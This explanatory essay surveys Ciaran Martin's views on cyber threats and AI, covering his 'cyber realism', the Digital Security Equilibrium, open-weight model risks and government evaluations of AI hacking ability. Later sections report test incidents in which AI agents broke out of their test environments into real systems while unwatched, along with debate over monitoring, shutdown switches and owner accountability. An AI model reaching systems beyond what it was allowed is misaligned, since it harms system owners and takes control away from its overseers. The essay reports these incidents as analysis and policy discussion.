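# Ciaran Martin on AI and cyber security policy

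## Who Ciaran Martin is and how he judges cyber threats

Ciaran Martin is a professor at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government and was the first chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises the public and companies on cyber security and helps handle major attacks. He argues that cyber attacks are a serious, chronic problem but not a catastrophic one, because they disrupt hospitals, factories and fuel supplies but do not flatten cities or win wars. He calls this way of judging threats cyber realism. He set it out before AI systems could do much hacking, and his later views on AI start from it.

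### Career and commercial interests

Martin read history at Oxford and then worked in the civil service for 23 years, much of it in the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, where he was director of security and intelligence and later helped negotiate the terms of the 2014 Scottish independence referendum. In December 2013 he became head of cyber security at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which both spies on foreign networks and protects British ones. Martin writes in *Ciaran's Cybery Substack* that he had no background in the field before then, and he describes what governments need to do about cyber security as "mostly about ignoring hype and doing sensible things".

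The NCSC opened in 2016 as the public-facing part of GCHQ, with Martin in charge. His last day was 31 August 2020, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2020), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that then vetted the jobs British officials took after leaving government. He joined Oxford the next month. Because GCHQ employs both attackers and defenders, and Martin sat on its board, he has some inside knowledge of how hard the more ambitious operations are. But he is bound by official secrecy for life, so he has to argue from public incidents.

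He works for the industry he comments on. He is managing director and strategic adviser at the investment firm Paladin Capital Group, according to its profile *Ciaran Martin*. The University of Texas School of Law, where he is a visiting professor, lists him as UK chair of the security company CyberCX and an adviser to another, Red Sift. The consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy CyberCX in August 2025. Since January 2023 he has also directed a network for security chiefs at the training company SANS Institute, which advertised him as host of one of its events in May 2026. He sat on the board of the Finnish security company WithSecure, which paid ordinary directors €38,000 a year, until its main shareholder installed a new board in November 2025. His earlier applications to ACOBA covered Palo Alto Networks, McKinsey and the browser-security firm Garrison, among others. The committee saw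 little risk that Garrison was rewarding him for decisions he made in office, but it barred him from lobbying the government for the firm for two years.

These ties could bias him in either direction. Security companies benefit when customers are frightened, and Martin spends much of his time telling people to be less frightened. But he usually recommends spending more on resilience, meaning an organisation's ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly, and some of that money would go to firms like the ones he advises. When the NCSC decided to retire two of its services, Mail Check and Web Check, in March 2026, he joined Red Sift's chief executive for the company's event *The future of Active Cyber Defence with Ciaran Martin and Rahul Powar*, whose topics included the maturity of the commercial market. He also has a role relevant to measuring harm, as chair of the technical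 committee of the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre.

### What a cyber operation can do

A cyber operation uses computer code to get into, or interfere with, somebody else's computers. The crudest kind floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, which doesn't require getting inside. More ambitious operations usually begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in its set-up. The owner can remove a software flaw by installing an update, known as a patch, but a patch may not exist or may not have been installed. An attacker who gets in must then stay unnoticed, find the part of the network that matters, and work out which commands will have the desired effect there. Criminals most often want money, and their standard tool is ransomware, which locks or steals data so they can demand payment.

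Attacks get much harder further along this path. Martin (2022) wrote in *Cyber Realism in a Time of War*, an essay published on the website Lawfare a week into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that almost anyone can try to take down a Russian government website. Low-skilled criminals can knock a medium-sized company offline, and too often a large one. In his account, slowing a country's trains by sabotaging the signals is usually much harder, and only a handful of states have that sort of capability.

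He chose trains because of an NBC News report from the day after the invasion began. It quoted an anonymous American official who thought that cyber weapons could do anything from slowing Russian trains to making them fall off the track. Martin answered that these are different kinds of event, and that the second happens only in Hollywood films. If an attacker breaks into a signalling system and disables it, the trains should stop, because railways are designed to stop trains when signals fail. Passengers are stranded, freight arrives late and the economy loses money. To derail a train, the attacker would need a computer that can be reprogrammed to drive it off the rails, and no railway "worthy of the name" has one. Air traffic controllers likewise have a fallback for landing planes if the whole network fails, whether by accident or attack.

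The example draws on the work of Thomas Rid, a scholar whose 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* Martin admires. Rid argues that code, unlike a missile, can cause physical harm only indirectly. It can steal information, undermine an opponent's standing or disrupt a machine. The argument is persuasive for railways and aircraft, but it depends more on good engineering than on anything inherent in code, and it would be less persuasive for a system without a safe fallback. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, did wreck machinery, by altering the instructions that controlled it. Martin treats Stuxnet as a sign of how difficult such sabotage is, since it took years.

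### Four limits on cyber weapons

The essay gives four reasons why governments cannot use these capabilities as they use missiles. Martin labels them ease, effectiveness, escalation and ethics.

Cyber operations are hard to carry out in practice. A leader cannot order a strike on an air defence network and expect a report of success the next day, because a targeted operation takes skill, luck and sometimes a lot of time. Even an operation that succeeds technically may not achieve its purpose. Outside a battlefield, that purpose is usually to change minds, as with sanctions, and Martin doubted that taking down the Kremlin's website or interrupting Russian television would change Vladimir Putin's. He cited the researchers Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, who had argued that eight years of Russian hacking made no material difference to the decisions of Ukraine's leaders.

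An operation large enough to change minds risks escalation. Russia had cut off electricity in Kyiv in 2015 and 2016, and Martin took it for granted that Russia and the major Western powers could disrupt each other's infrastructure on a large scale. But if someone did this to the British or American grid, everybody would know who it was. He called the idea of a decisive but secret cyber strike "one of the most dangerous mischaracterizations of the domain". In the discussion after his lecture at King's College London, *Cyber-weapons are called viruses for a reason* (2020), he had argued that a rational government that will not hit an opponent with a physical weapon will not do it with code either, since the opponent will hit back in both cases. The lecture ranked operations on a five-tier ladder. The lowest tier, according to the Foreign Policy Centre's *The ethics of offensive cyber operations*,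 is hacking an adversary's devices for national security purposes. Martin wanted Western governments to be wary of climbing the ladder. BBC News reported him saying that he was no digital pacifist, but that we "militarise the internet at our peril".

Martin thought ethics was unlikely to trouble Putin, but Western governments would have to ask whether they were willing to do to Russian hospitals what criminals had done to Irish ones. President Biden had already given Putin a list of 16 sectors that hackers should leave alone.

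Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and had predicted the start of the war very precisely, was not reassured. He feared that a Kremlin cornered by sanctions and military failure would lash out, and that Russia and the United States would end up trying to destroy each other's critical infrastructure. Martin accepted that a desperate Putin might use everything he had, and that repeated attacks could cause major disruption in the West, "though most probably not death and destruction". The two men therefore disagreed less about whether escalation could happen than about how bad it could get. The four limits bear mainly on whether it could happen, so Martin has to rely on the railway argument to show that the damage would be limited.

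The war in Ukraine has supported his view more than the predictions of cyberwar, though he has added a qualification. In a 2023 speech in Wellington, *Ciaran Martin addresses the Victoria University Centre for Strategic Studies*, he acknowledged that Russia had knocked out the Viasat satellite communications system over Ukraine at the time of the invasion, which made Ukrainian commanders' work harder. He also said Ukraine had faced the most sustained cyber assault of any nation. It held up partly because it had prepared, and partly because it moved its government systems onto American cloud services within days, so Russia had to attack Microsoft and Amazon rather than a poor country's ageing computers. This is an important addition to the 2022 essay, because if strong defence partly explains why the predicted damage did not occur, less prepared countries should take less comfort from Ukraine's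 experience.

### Serious harm from accidents and criminals

Martin expected to be accused of complacency, and he replied in the essay that an accurate picture of the risk helps people prepare better. He supported the American and British governments' call for heightened alert in 2022. He worried that a Russian operation might spread by mistake, or that Moscow might encourage its criminals to do more damage, and there were precedents for both.

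In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukrainian targets with malicious software now known as NotPetya. It spread around the world, reaching even a Cadbury chocolate factory in Tasmania, and caused about $10 billion in commercial damage. The shipping company Maersk was among the worst hit, and the drug maker Merck later won an insurance payout of more than $1.4 billion. A month earlier North Korea had released WannaCry, which also spread globally and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, apparently by accident. Martin, who was running the NCSC at the time, recalled that it immediately treated WannaCry as a major national incident, long before anyone knew for sure who was responsible. He has pointed out that more competent hackers would have done less harm in both cases.

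The two cases from 2021 involved criminals much less skilled than state hackers. One group attacked the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The hackers did not touch the pipeline itself, but the company shut it off because it could not bill its customers, and petrol stations ran short. The other attack, by the Conti group, locked the systems that Ireland's health service used to book appointments, and hospitals across the country postponed cancer operations and diagnostic tests. According to Martin, regulatory procedures began only after three days of chaos, when some personal data leaked. In effect, the law required the health service to put patients' data ahead of their treatment.

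The Irish attack is also the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the milder parts of his argument. In 2022 he wrote that cyber attacks rarely if ever kill or physically hurt anyone, and he distinguished disrupting health care administration from bombing a hospital. A year later he said the Irish attack showed that hackers could endanger human safety, though not in the way Hollywood had imagined. A delayed cancer operation may well shorten a life without anyone seeing it happen, so "chronic disruption" has to be read as including such harm.

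Martin sets a higher bar for a cyber catastrophe than insurers do. In 2020 he spoke of "attritional harm" from a constant wave of low- and medium-level attacks. Insurers use nearly the same word for the routine claims they have learned to handle, according to a Lawfare article based on ten interviews with cyber insurance executives. They worry more about a single attack that hits many companies at once, which they call a cyber catastrophe. By that standard, NotPetya was at least a small one. Martin means something closer to mass death or the collapse of a society by the term, so a reader who has the insurers' meaning in mind will think he is more optimistic than he is.

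### The case against frightening people

If the usual victim is a booking system or an office network, ordinary organisations have to do most of the defending, and Martin thinks decades of doomsday talk have discouraged them from doing it. The security trade calls exaggerated warnings FUD, for fear, uncertainty and doubt. The best-known example dates from 2012, when the US defence secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which foreign hackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, roughly the scenario that Martin's railway example rules out.

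In Computer Weekly's interview *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he called the effect of such talk "accidentally a bit infantilising". He argued that people who grew up in the Cold War might have worried about nuclear Armageddon but knew they could do nothing about it, and that a company told it faces a cyber threat on a similar scale will conclude that dealing with it is what it pays taxes for. In the Wellington speech, he said that hype also sends defenders after "the spectacular exception instead of the mundanely invidious". His example was a June 2023 story, run by news outlets around the world, that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its human operator. Within hours it emerged that nobody had died and no such exercise had taken place, and the officer who had told the story then explained that it was closer to a thought experiment. In January 2025, Martin and his co-host James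 Lyne devoted a special episode of their SANS Institute podcast to FUD and the risks it creates.

Panetta defended his language in CyberScoop's *What gets lost in 'cyber Pearl Harbor'-style rhetoric*, a 2021 article that also quotes Martin. He conceded that the phrase had become less useful, and less relevant among professionals, but he thought the public still did not grasp how much an attack could affect their lives. He called strong language "a club across the head" for those who would not listen. He had some reason for alarm in 2012, when hackers had just wiped or destroyed more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Martin's account of the psychology is plausible but still a conjecture, since both men argued from experience and neither offered evidence of how companies behave after hearing such warnings.

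Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) takes a similar view to Martin's. It criticised the language around a speech by the British minister Pat McFadden, who had said that Russia could turn off the lights for millions. It added that such talk flatters Russia by making its hackers look stronger than they are, and noted that none of the predicted systemic collapses had occurred. Martin's *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI* (2025) made the same observation, then asked what had prevented such collapses and whether AI would change that. The NCSC, the agency he founded, has since become more alarmed. Its *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

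## Why cyber catastrophe has not happened, and whether AI changes that

Martin argues that cyber catastrophe has not happened because three conditions have held at the same time. People do not leave their safety entirely to computers. Only a few governments, which weigh the consequences, hold the most destructive tools. Whatever helps attackers can help defenders at least as much. He calls this combination the Digital Security Equilibrium and set it out most fully in *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, a June 2025 Blavatnik School of Government essay. He thought it was too early to tell whether the equilibrium would survive AI, but he was fairly confident about safety, hopeful about defenders, and worried about who would get powerful tools.

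Martin writes that keeping the equilibrium will take sustained effort and good policy over many years, and he describes nothing that would restore it automatically after a shock. Of his three conditions, safety does the most to prevent mass death, because as long as trains stop when their signals fail, a hacker with excellent tools can strand passengers but cannot kill them by the hundred. The other two mainly affect how often serious disruption happens and how far it spreads. AI could therefore make cyber attacks much worse without causing a catastrophe in Martin's sense.

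### Human safety does not rest on computers alone

Martin starts from the difference between security and safety, for which English has separate words but French and Spanish each have one. Aviation security can be poor, and hackers and accidental IT faults have grounded whole fleets at great cost. Yet aviation's safety record this century is good, because safety in the air relies on much more than secure computers. He argues that nobody would willingly board a plane if a hacked or broken computer left the pilot and ground staff unable to do anything.

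Martin's main example is the accidental failure of Britain's air traffic control system in August 2023. Airlines cancelled and diverted huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, which he credits to backup communications and manual flying. The fault was in the software that processes flight plans, and controllers still had radar and radio, so this was a milder test than losing everything at once. Still, the controllers fell back on a slower, manual way of doing the work, which is the mechanism Martin has in mind.

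In the shorter version of the essay, Martin calls healthcare "the glaring exception" because a network failure can disrupt the scheduling of life-saving operations. He cites a 2023 University of Minnesota study, which estimated that ransomware attacks caused the deaths of between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the American public insurance scheme, mostly for people over 65, so the figure leaves out most younger patients. It is also uncertain, because nobody can be sure that a critically ill patient would have lived if the hospital's computers had worked. The estimate is equivalent to roughly seven to eleven deaths a year in one group of patients in one country, while official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyber attacks. In Britain, criminals attacked Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service,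 in 2024. The NCSC described the impact on citizens as significant in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* (2024).

Martin treats healthcare as a special case, but the same reasoning covers any service that people cannot safely go without, including electricity and clean water if an outage lasts for weeks. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (2026), an article for the American government's Idaho National Laboratory, Micah Steffenson argues that society connected its power grids, water systems and hospitals for efficiency and put off dealing with the security risks. This does not refute Martin, because a water plant connected to a network still has its manual valves. But the connections make it easier for one attack to reach several of these services at once, and a fallback that works for a day may not work for a month.

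Martin thinks preserving this condition under AI is "a straightforward choice", and he found the early signs encouraging. A decade earlier, people had predicted that human drivers would have left the roads by now. They are still there because societies took the time to work on the safety of driverless cars and on public confidence in them. The example is less reassuring than he suggests, because he also expects autonomous vehicles to replace driven ones eventually, and to be safer. A car with no driver has nobody to take over, so its passengers will depend on the machine to bring itself to a stop. The condition requires a safe way to fail, which may or may not involve a person.

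In August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, no more autonomy than they need, to keep people overseeing them and to have an emergency shutdown ready, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026). A month earlier its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, had described a national defence system whose agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a human, Computer Weekly reported. The two positions are compatible if the agents can take only actions that are easy to undo. But a shutdown switch helps only if people can carry on without the agents, and staff who no longer do a job by hand may forget how. Organisations have good reasons, especially speed, to hand over control gradually, so they could lose their last manual fallback without ever deciding to give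 it up. Using more agents will probably weaken their ability to work without them unless regulators require operators to keep and rehearse their fallbacks.

The essay doesn't say what would count against its argument. The clearest evidence would be a computer failure outside healthcare that killed people because nobody could override the system or stop it safely. An accident would count as much as an attack, because the same fallback has to handle both. More hospital deaths after ransomware attacks would show that the existing exception, healthcare, was getting worse, but not that the problem had spread to other sectors.

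### Few actors hold the most destructive tools

Martin argued in a 2022 essay that cyber operations, unlike nuclear weapons, vary widely in difficulty, and that few attackers can carry out the hardest ones. His examples are Stuxnet and Russia's 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, which took its channels off the air. He writes that such operations require years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure, organisation and some luck. Stuxnet fits that description better than the TV5 Monde attack does, since BBC News reported in 2016 that the hackers first entered the broadcaster's network less than three months before they struck.

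Most attackers lack the resources for a catastrophic cyber attack, and the few that have them are governments with something to lose. Martin points to an American assessment that China could launch devastating attacks on US critical infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious escalation, most likely over Taiwan.

An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 makes that restraint look less dependable. The UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service, and the NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The attack's failure supports Martin's view that these operations are difficult. But if the attribution is right, somebody in Russia thought it worth the risk to attack a NATO member with which Russia was not at war.

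Martin called this condition "the most worrying and fraying part of the equilibrium" when he considered AI. He thinks that although AI does not create magical new weapons, it improves some malicious tools and makes attacks cheaper and easier, which could bring in people who do not weigh their actions as governments do. He had in mind terrorist groups with nihilistic tendencies, which have long wanted powerful cyber capabilities but never acquired them.

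Martin saw a warning in Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It gave users abilities normally limited to the most capable states, and it was on sale to a wide range of buyers. Lindy Cameron, his successor at the NCSC, had raised the same problem in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2021, Chatham House* (2021). NSO's customers had reportedly marked tens of thousands of phone numbers as potential targets, and less capable actors could buy tools they were unable to build themselves. NSO denies selling inappropriately, though Martin notes that the US has sanctioned it under both recent presidents. Pegasus only spies on people, but he fears that destructive tools could spread in the same way. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall process in 2024 to deal with spyware internationally, but he thought that global governance had so far done little to reduce the risk.

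Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may be even harder to control. Governments can sanction NSO, and NSO can cut off a customer, but nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. People can copy it, run it in private and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC said on 1 December 2026 that open models would likely gain abilities comparable to those of the newest closed models during 2027.

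The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version and 33% for its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account unusually frank for a model launch, but warned that outsiders could not check the figures until the company published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. If the figures are right, the filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain. A model that gets much better at programming apparently also gets much better at hacking, even when its developer leaves cyberattack material out of its training. Once the weights are public,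 anyone can try to train the model on the missing material.

This does not enable everyone to carry out an operation like Stuxnet, because writing code that exploits a flaw is only one stage of it. Real attacks show the same limit so far. In November 2026 the NCSC described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for authorised security testing that lets AI agents run an attack. The attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. But Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, an article for the news site The Record, that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI has clearly made ordinary break-ins possible for more people, but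 there is no comparable evidence yet for the destructive operations that this condition is about.

Such evidence would be a criminal or terrorist group sabotaging a power grid or a factory's machinery without a state's help, particularly if the attack took weeks to prepare rather than years. If a government succeeded in something like the Polish attack outside any wider crisis, that would instead mean that only a few actors still had the tools, but that they had stopped holding back.

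### Attackers' tools also serve defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use software that finds weaknesses. Martin's main example is vulnerability scanning, in which a program probes large parts of the internet for networks that still have a known flaw. Attackers use the results to choose whom to break into, and defenders use them to warn the owners. Which side gains depends on who scans better and whether the owners act on the warning. When defenders detect malicious code or a vulnerability, the security industry commonly publishes the fix so that everyone can use it. Martin judges that the contest has been uneven but "broadly at least neutral", since attackers have won many times without ever gaining comprehensive superiority.

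Martin told Computer Weekly that he was optimistic about AI's effect on this contest, saying of scanning that "by and large, that has to come out in our favour". His reasons were mostly economic. He argued that attackers benefit from recklessness and a lack of ethics, but defenders have the rule of law and market economies that speed up innovation, and the companies that build technology are the ones able to secure it. In March 2025, Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, polled an audience of security professionals and was surprised that they thought AI favoured attackers. He remained broadly optimistic about defenders as long as they deployed new technology quickly. Martin broadly agreed with him and thought the field tended to be pessimistic.

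Martin is more guarded in the essay. He writes that defenders will not necessarily lose, but that they must keep up with attackers, so security agencies need their own specialists and the West needs a thriving private security industry. The second recommendation would benefit the companies he works for, which is a reason to check whether people without that interest support it.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that attackers and defenders cannot use the same tools equally well. He argued this in a September 2026 blog post, which Alexander Martin (2026) summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacking agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works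 or it doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defending agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded. It also works on live systems, where a faulty patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender is trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", and he regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem.

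Chismon and Ciaran Martin disagree less than it first appears. Martin's optimism is mainly about finding weaknesses, which AI can do for either side, while Chismon's doubts are about fixing them. Martin had already written that a warning matters only if somebody acts on it. Chismon thinks organisations can start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts, and then judge riskier uses by how much an action affects and whether they can reverse it. But he gives a good reason to doubt that better scanning alone will favour defenders. If AI doubles the number of flaws that both sides find, and organisations still need a week of meetings to approve a patch, attackers gain.

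The NCSC as a whole still expects defenders to have the long-term advantage. In its November 2026 annual review, it reasoned that defenders own or operate the systems under attack, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It added that this advantage "is not a given" and requires investment (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Some early results come from Project DROMOS, a pilot in which the government used frontier AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities.

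By September 2026 software makers were also issuing patches at record rates, and officials had not observed a comparable rise in attacks. In October alone, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence so far for Martin's view, because defenders seem to have benefited first from AI's ability to find flaws. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw on everybody else's machines. The NCSC found that even hackers linked to states often got in through flaws that had patches available.

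By late November the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Alexander Martin. Attacks overall may not have risen as much, since some criminals may be using AI for what they used to do by hand. The agency also said that the activity was noisy, which makes it easy to detect for now, and that good basic security could prevent nearly all of it. So the first reported rise in AI-assisted attacks came months after the surge in patches, and defenders who used that time well should have lost little.

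In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* anticipated a growing divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. A single measure of the balance between attack and defence would hide this divide. A bank with its own security team may become safer while a small hospital with old computers becomes much easier to attack, and an average of the two would look neutral. Martin's safety condition is also weakest for hospitals like this one.

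The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and the agency's annual review both assess the threat up to 2028. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by then attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in June 2026 that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. These forecasts are alarming, but Martin could accept them all and still expect no catastrophe, because they describe more and faster attacks of a familiar kind. Ransomware had already hit critical infrastructure in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example.

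Regular break-ins at organisations that patch promptly and follow good practice would be evidence against Martin's view, because they would show that defenders' tools were no longer offsetting attackers' tools. A widening gap between the time attackers need to exploit a flaw and the time owners need to fix it would be an earlier sign. KBY Technologies reported that the NCSC, in its advice of 1 December 2026, asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. That leaves little time for the human judgement that Chismon thinks each change needs.

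## His reading of AI models' hacking abilities in 2026

Ten months after Martin published his essay on the Digital Security Equilibrium, AI hacking became front-page news. In his comments since then, he has mostly accepted the test results on the models' abilities but has disputed the conclusions people draw from those results about harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could cause serious cyber security threats if released to the public. It instead gave access to selected organisations through a consortium called Project Glasswing. In a leaked draft quoted by the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 19*, Anthropic explained that early access would give defenders "a headstart" before a wave of similar models arrived. The governor of the Bank of England warned of systemic cyber risks. The following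 week the British government told businesses in an open letter to strengthen their defences, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*.

The letter cited tests by AISI, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In one kind, "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time, and a real attacker has to carry out dozens of connected steps across many machines.

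AISI tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. By that average it was a solid but not radical improvement, though the three complete takeovers matter more to a potential victim. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget could probably have got further. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial machinery.

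AISI noted the limits of its test. It had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no security staff and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had given it access. It could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems.

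Martin told The Record that the evaluation had "brought much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He said the results showed that AI's hacking abilities were accelerating even faster than people had thought. However, he compared Mythos to a football striker who is brilliant against teams with no goalkeeper but has yet to face one like Italy's Gianluigi Donnarumma. He said Anthropic and other companies were giving everyone a "transfer window", the period in which clubs may sign new players, and he wanted organisations to use it urgently to upgrade their defences.

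The image is fair to the test, but it could wrongly reassure the many real organisations that have no goalkeeper either. A small firm without security staff is not so different from AISI's simulated company. A model doesn't have to beat the best defenders to cause more of the chronic disruption that Martin has worried about for years. Some states also seem to be working on ways to attack well-defended networks. Earlier in the year, The Record's publisher had reported on leaked Chinese documents outlining plans for AI systems that could move through such networks undetected.

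Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, was more cautious about the model than Martin was. He warned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat, since people had made similar claims about previous generations of AI tools. But like Martin, he thought the steady spread of hacking ability should make organisations reassess their defences.

Others suspected Anthropic's motives. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described the company's warnings as a modern "FUD strategy" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and traced the approach to 2019, when OpenAI declined to release its trained GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the warnings as marketing, since AISI is a government body with nothing to sell, though Anthropic may well benefit if people think its products are dangerously powerful.

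The transfer window turned out to be short, giving organisations that planned to use it perhaps half a year. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, matching the result that had caused the alarm in April. On 26 June Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos moot. In his reading, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed that anyone could keep such abilities in safe hands. AISI's work suggested that open models were four to six months behind the frontier, KBY Technologies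 reported, so they would probably match the April version of Mythos between August and October.

### The summer's testing incidents and the charge of FUD

Alexander Martin reported in The Record that, in security tests that summer, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems outside the test. Ciaran Martin responded on his Substack newsletter, where he had posted nothing since January 2024. On 29 July he published "From Frenzy to Freakout", subtitled "AI and the New Wave of Cyber FUD". "Control. Ownership. Perspective." followed on 5 August, and "Welcome to FUD-tier AI!", billed as a newsletter about frontier AI's "wild ride" through cyber security, on 2 September. Later that month he wrote about the law in "Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security".

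Martin wrote the August post, *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, after AISI disclosed an incident of its own, the third such disclosure in three weeks, following those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the most urgent problem was also surprisingly easy to fix. In all three cases nobody had watched the AI agent in real time, and it was unclear whether anyone could have stopped it. He called this way of testing "indefensible" and argued that anyone testing an agent should monitor it and be able to switch it off. AISI had promised to do both from then on, and he wanted everyone else to do the same.

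Martin criticised AISI less harshly than the two companies, which he said had not been as explicit about changing their methods. He also thought the companies' accounts put an unhelpful emphasis on how powerful the models were. AISI had run its test a week after OpenAI's disclosure, though, so it already had a warning. Martin acknowledged the timing, and suspected that AISI's main regret was not having changed its procedures immediately.

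AISI suggested in its report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Schneier agreed that a better prompt might have avoided that problem, but said "there's no way to do this universally", because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp. He still considered the testing essential and thought AISI was "doing great work", according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If Schneier is right about instructions, Martin's off switch is the better safeguard, because it works even when nobody foresaw the misunderstanding.

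An off switch in a laboratory does not stop agents that other people run, so Martin wanted every AI agent to have an owner who answers for what it does. He took the idea from Jack Watling, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute. A commander who bombs a building full of civilians by mistake is responsible for their deaths, and is equally responsible if he sends in a swarm of robots that kills them. Martin pointed out that Western governments had already applied this reasoning to WannaCry and NotPetya when they held North Korea and Russia accountable for the damage done by software those countries had released, even though most of it was unintended.

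Martin admitted that this would be "fiendishly difficult" to put into practice. The rule works well against a company that deploys an agent carelessly, because everyone knows whose agent it is. It protects much less against criminals who run open-weight models in private, since they already break the law and are hard to find.

The three incidents took place in highly artificial tests, with the models' normal safety features removed, and Martin put the real-world harm at "negligible; arguably it is zero". He wrote that there was "no cyberapocalypse, and no sign of one". In the same fortnight, Iran appeared to have broken into the water supply in Minnesota, and possibly in seven other states. Martin thought only considerable recovery work had kept the taps running. He called this "genuinely terrifying", said it had nothing to do with AI, and complained that the British media had barely noticed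 it while covering the AI incidents at length.

Martin is persuasive on the media's priorities, but "arguably zero" is too generous. He reasons that getting into a network is not harmful in itself. But his own comparison with NotPetya suggests that an agent that goes beyond its owner's intentions can do enormous damage if it happens to be destructive. The summer's agents were not trying to destroy anything, which is a good reason to stay calm about these incidents but gives little assurance about future ones.

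AI threats have also become harder to separate from older ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* described reports that Iranian and Chinese hacking groups were using AI to launch far more attacks, including on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. If hostile states are using AI, defenders can't treat it as a distraction from those states, though the reports don't show that AI played any part in Minnesota.

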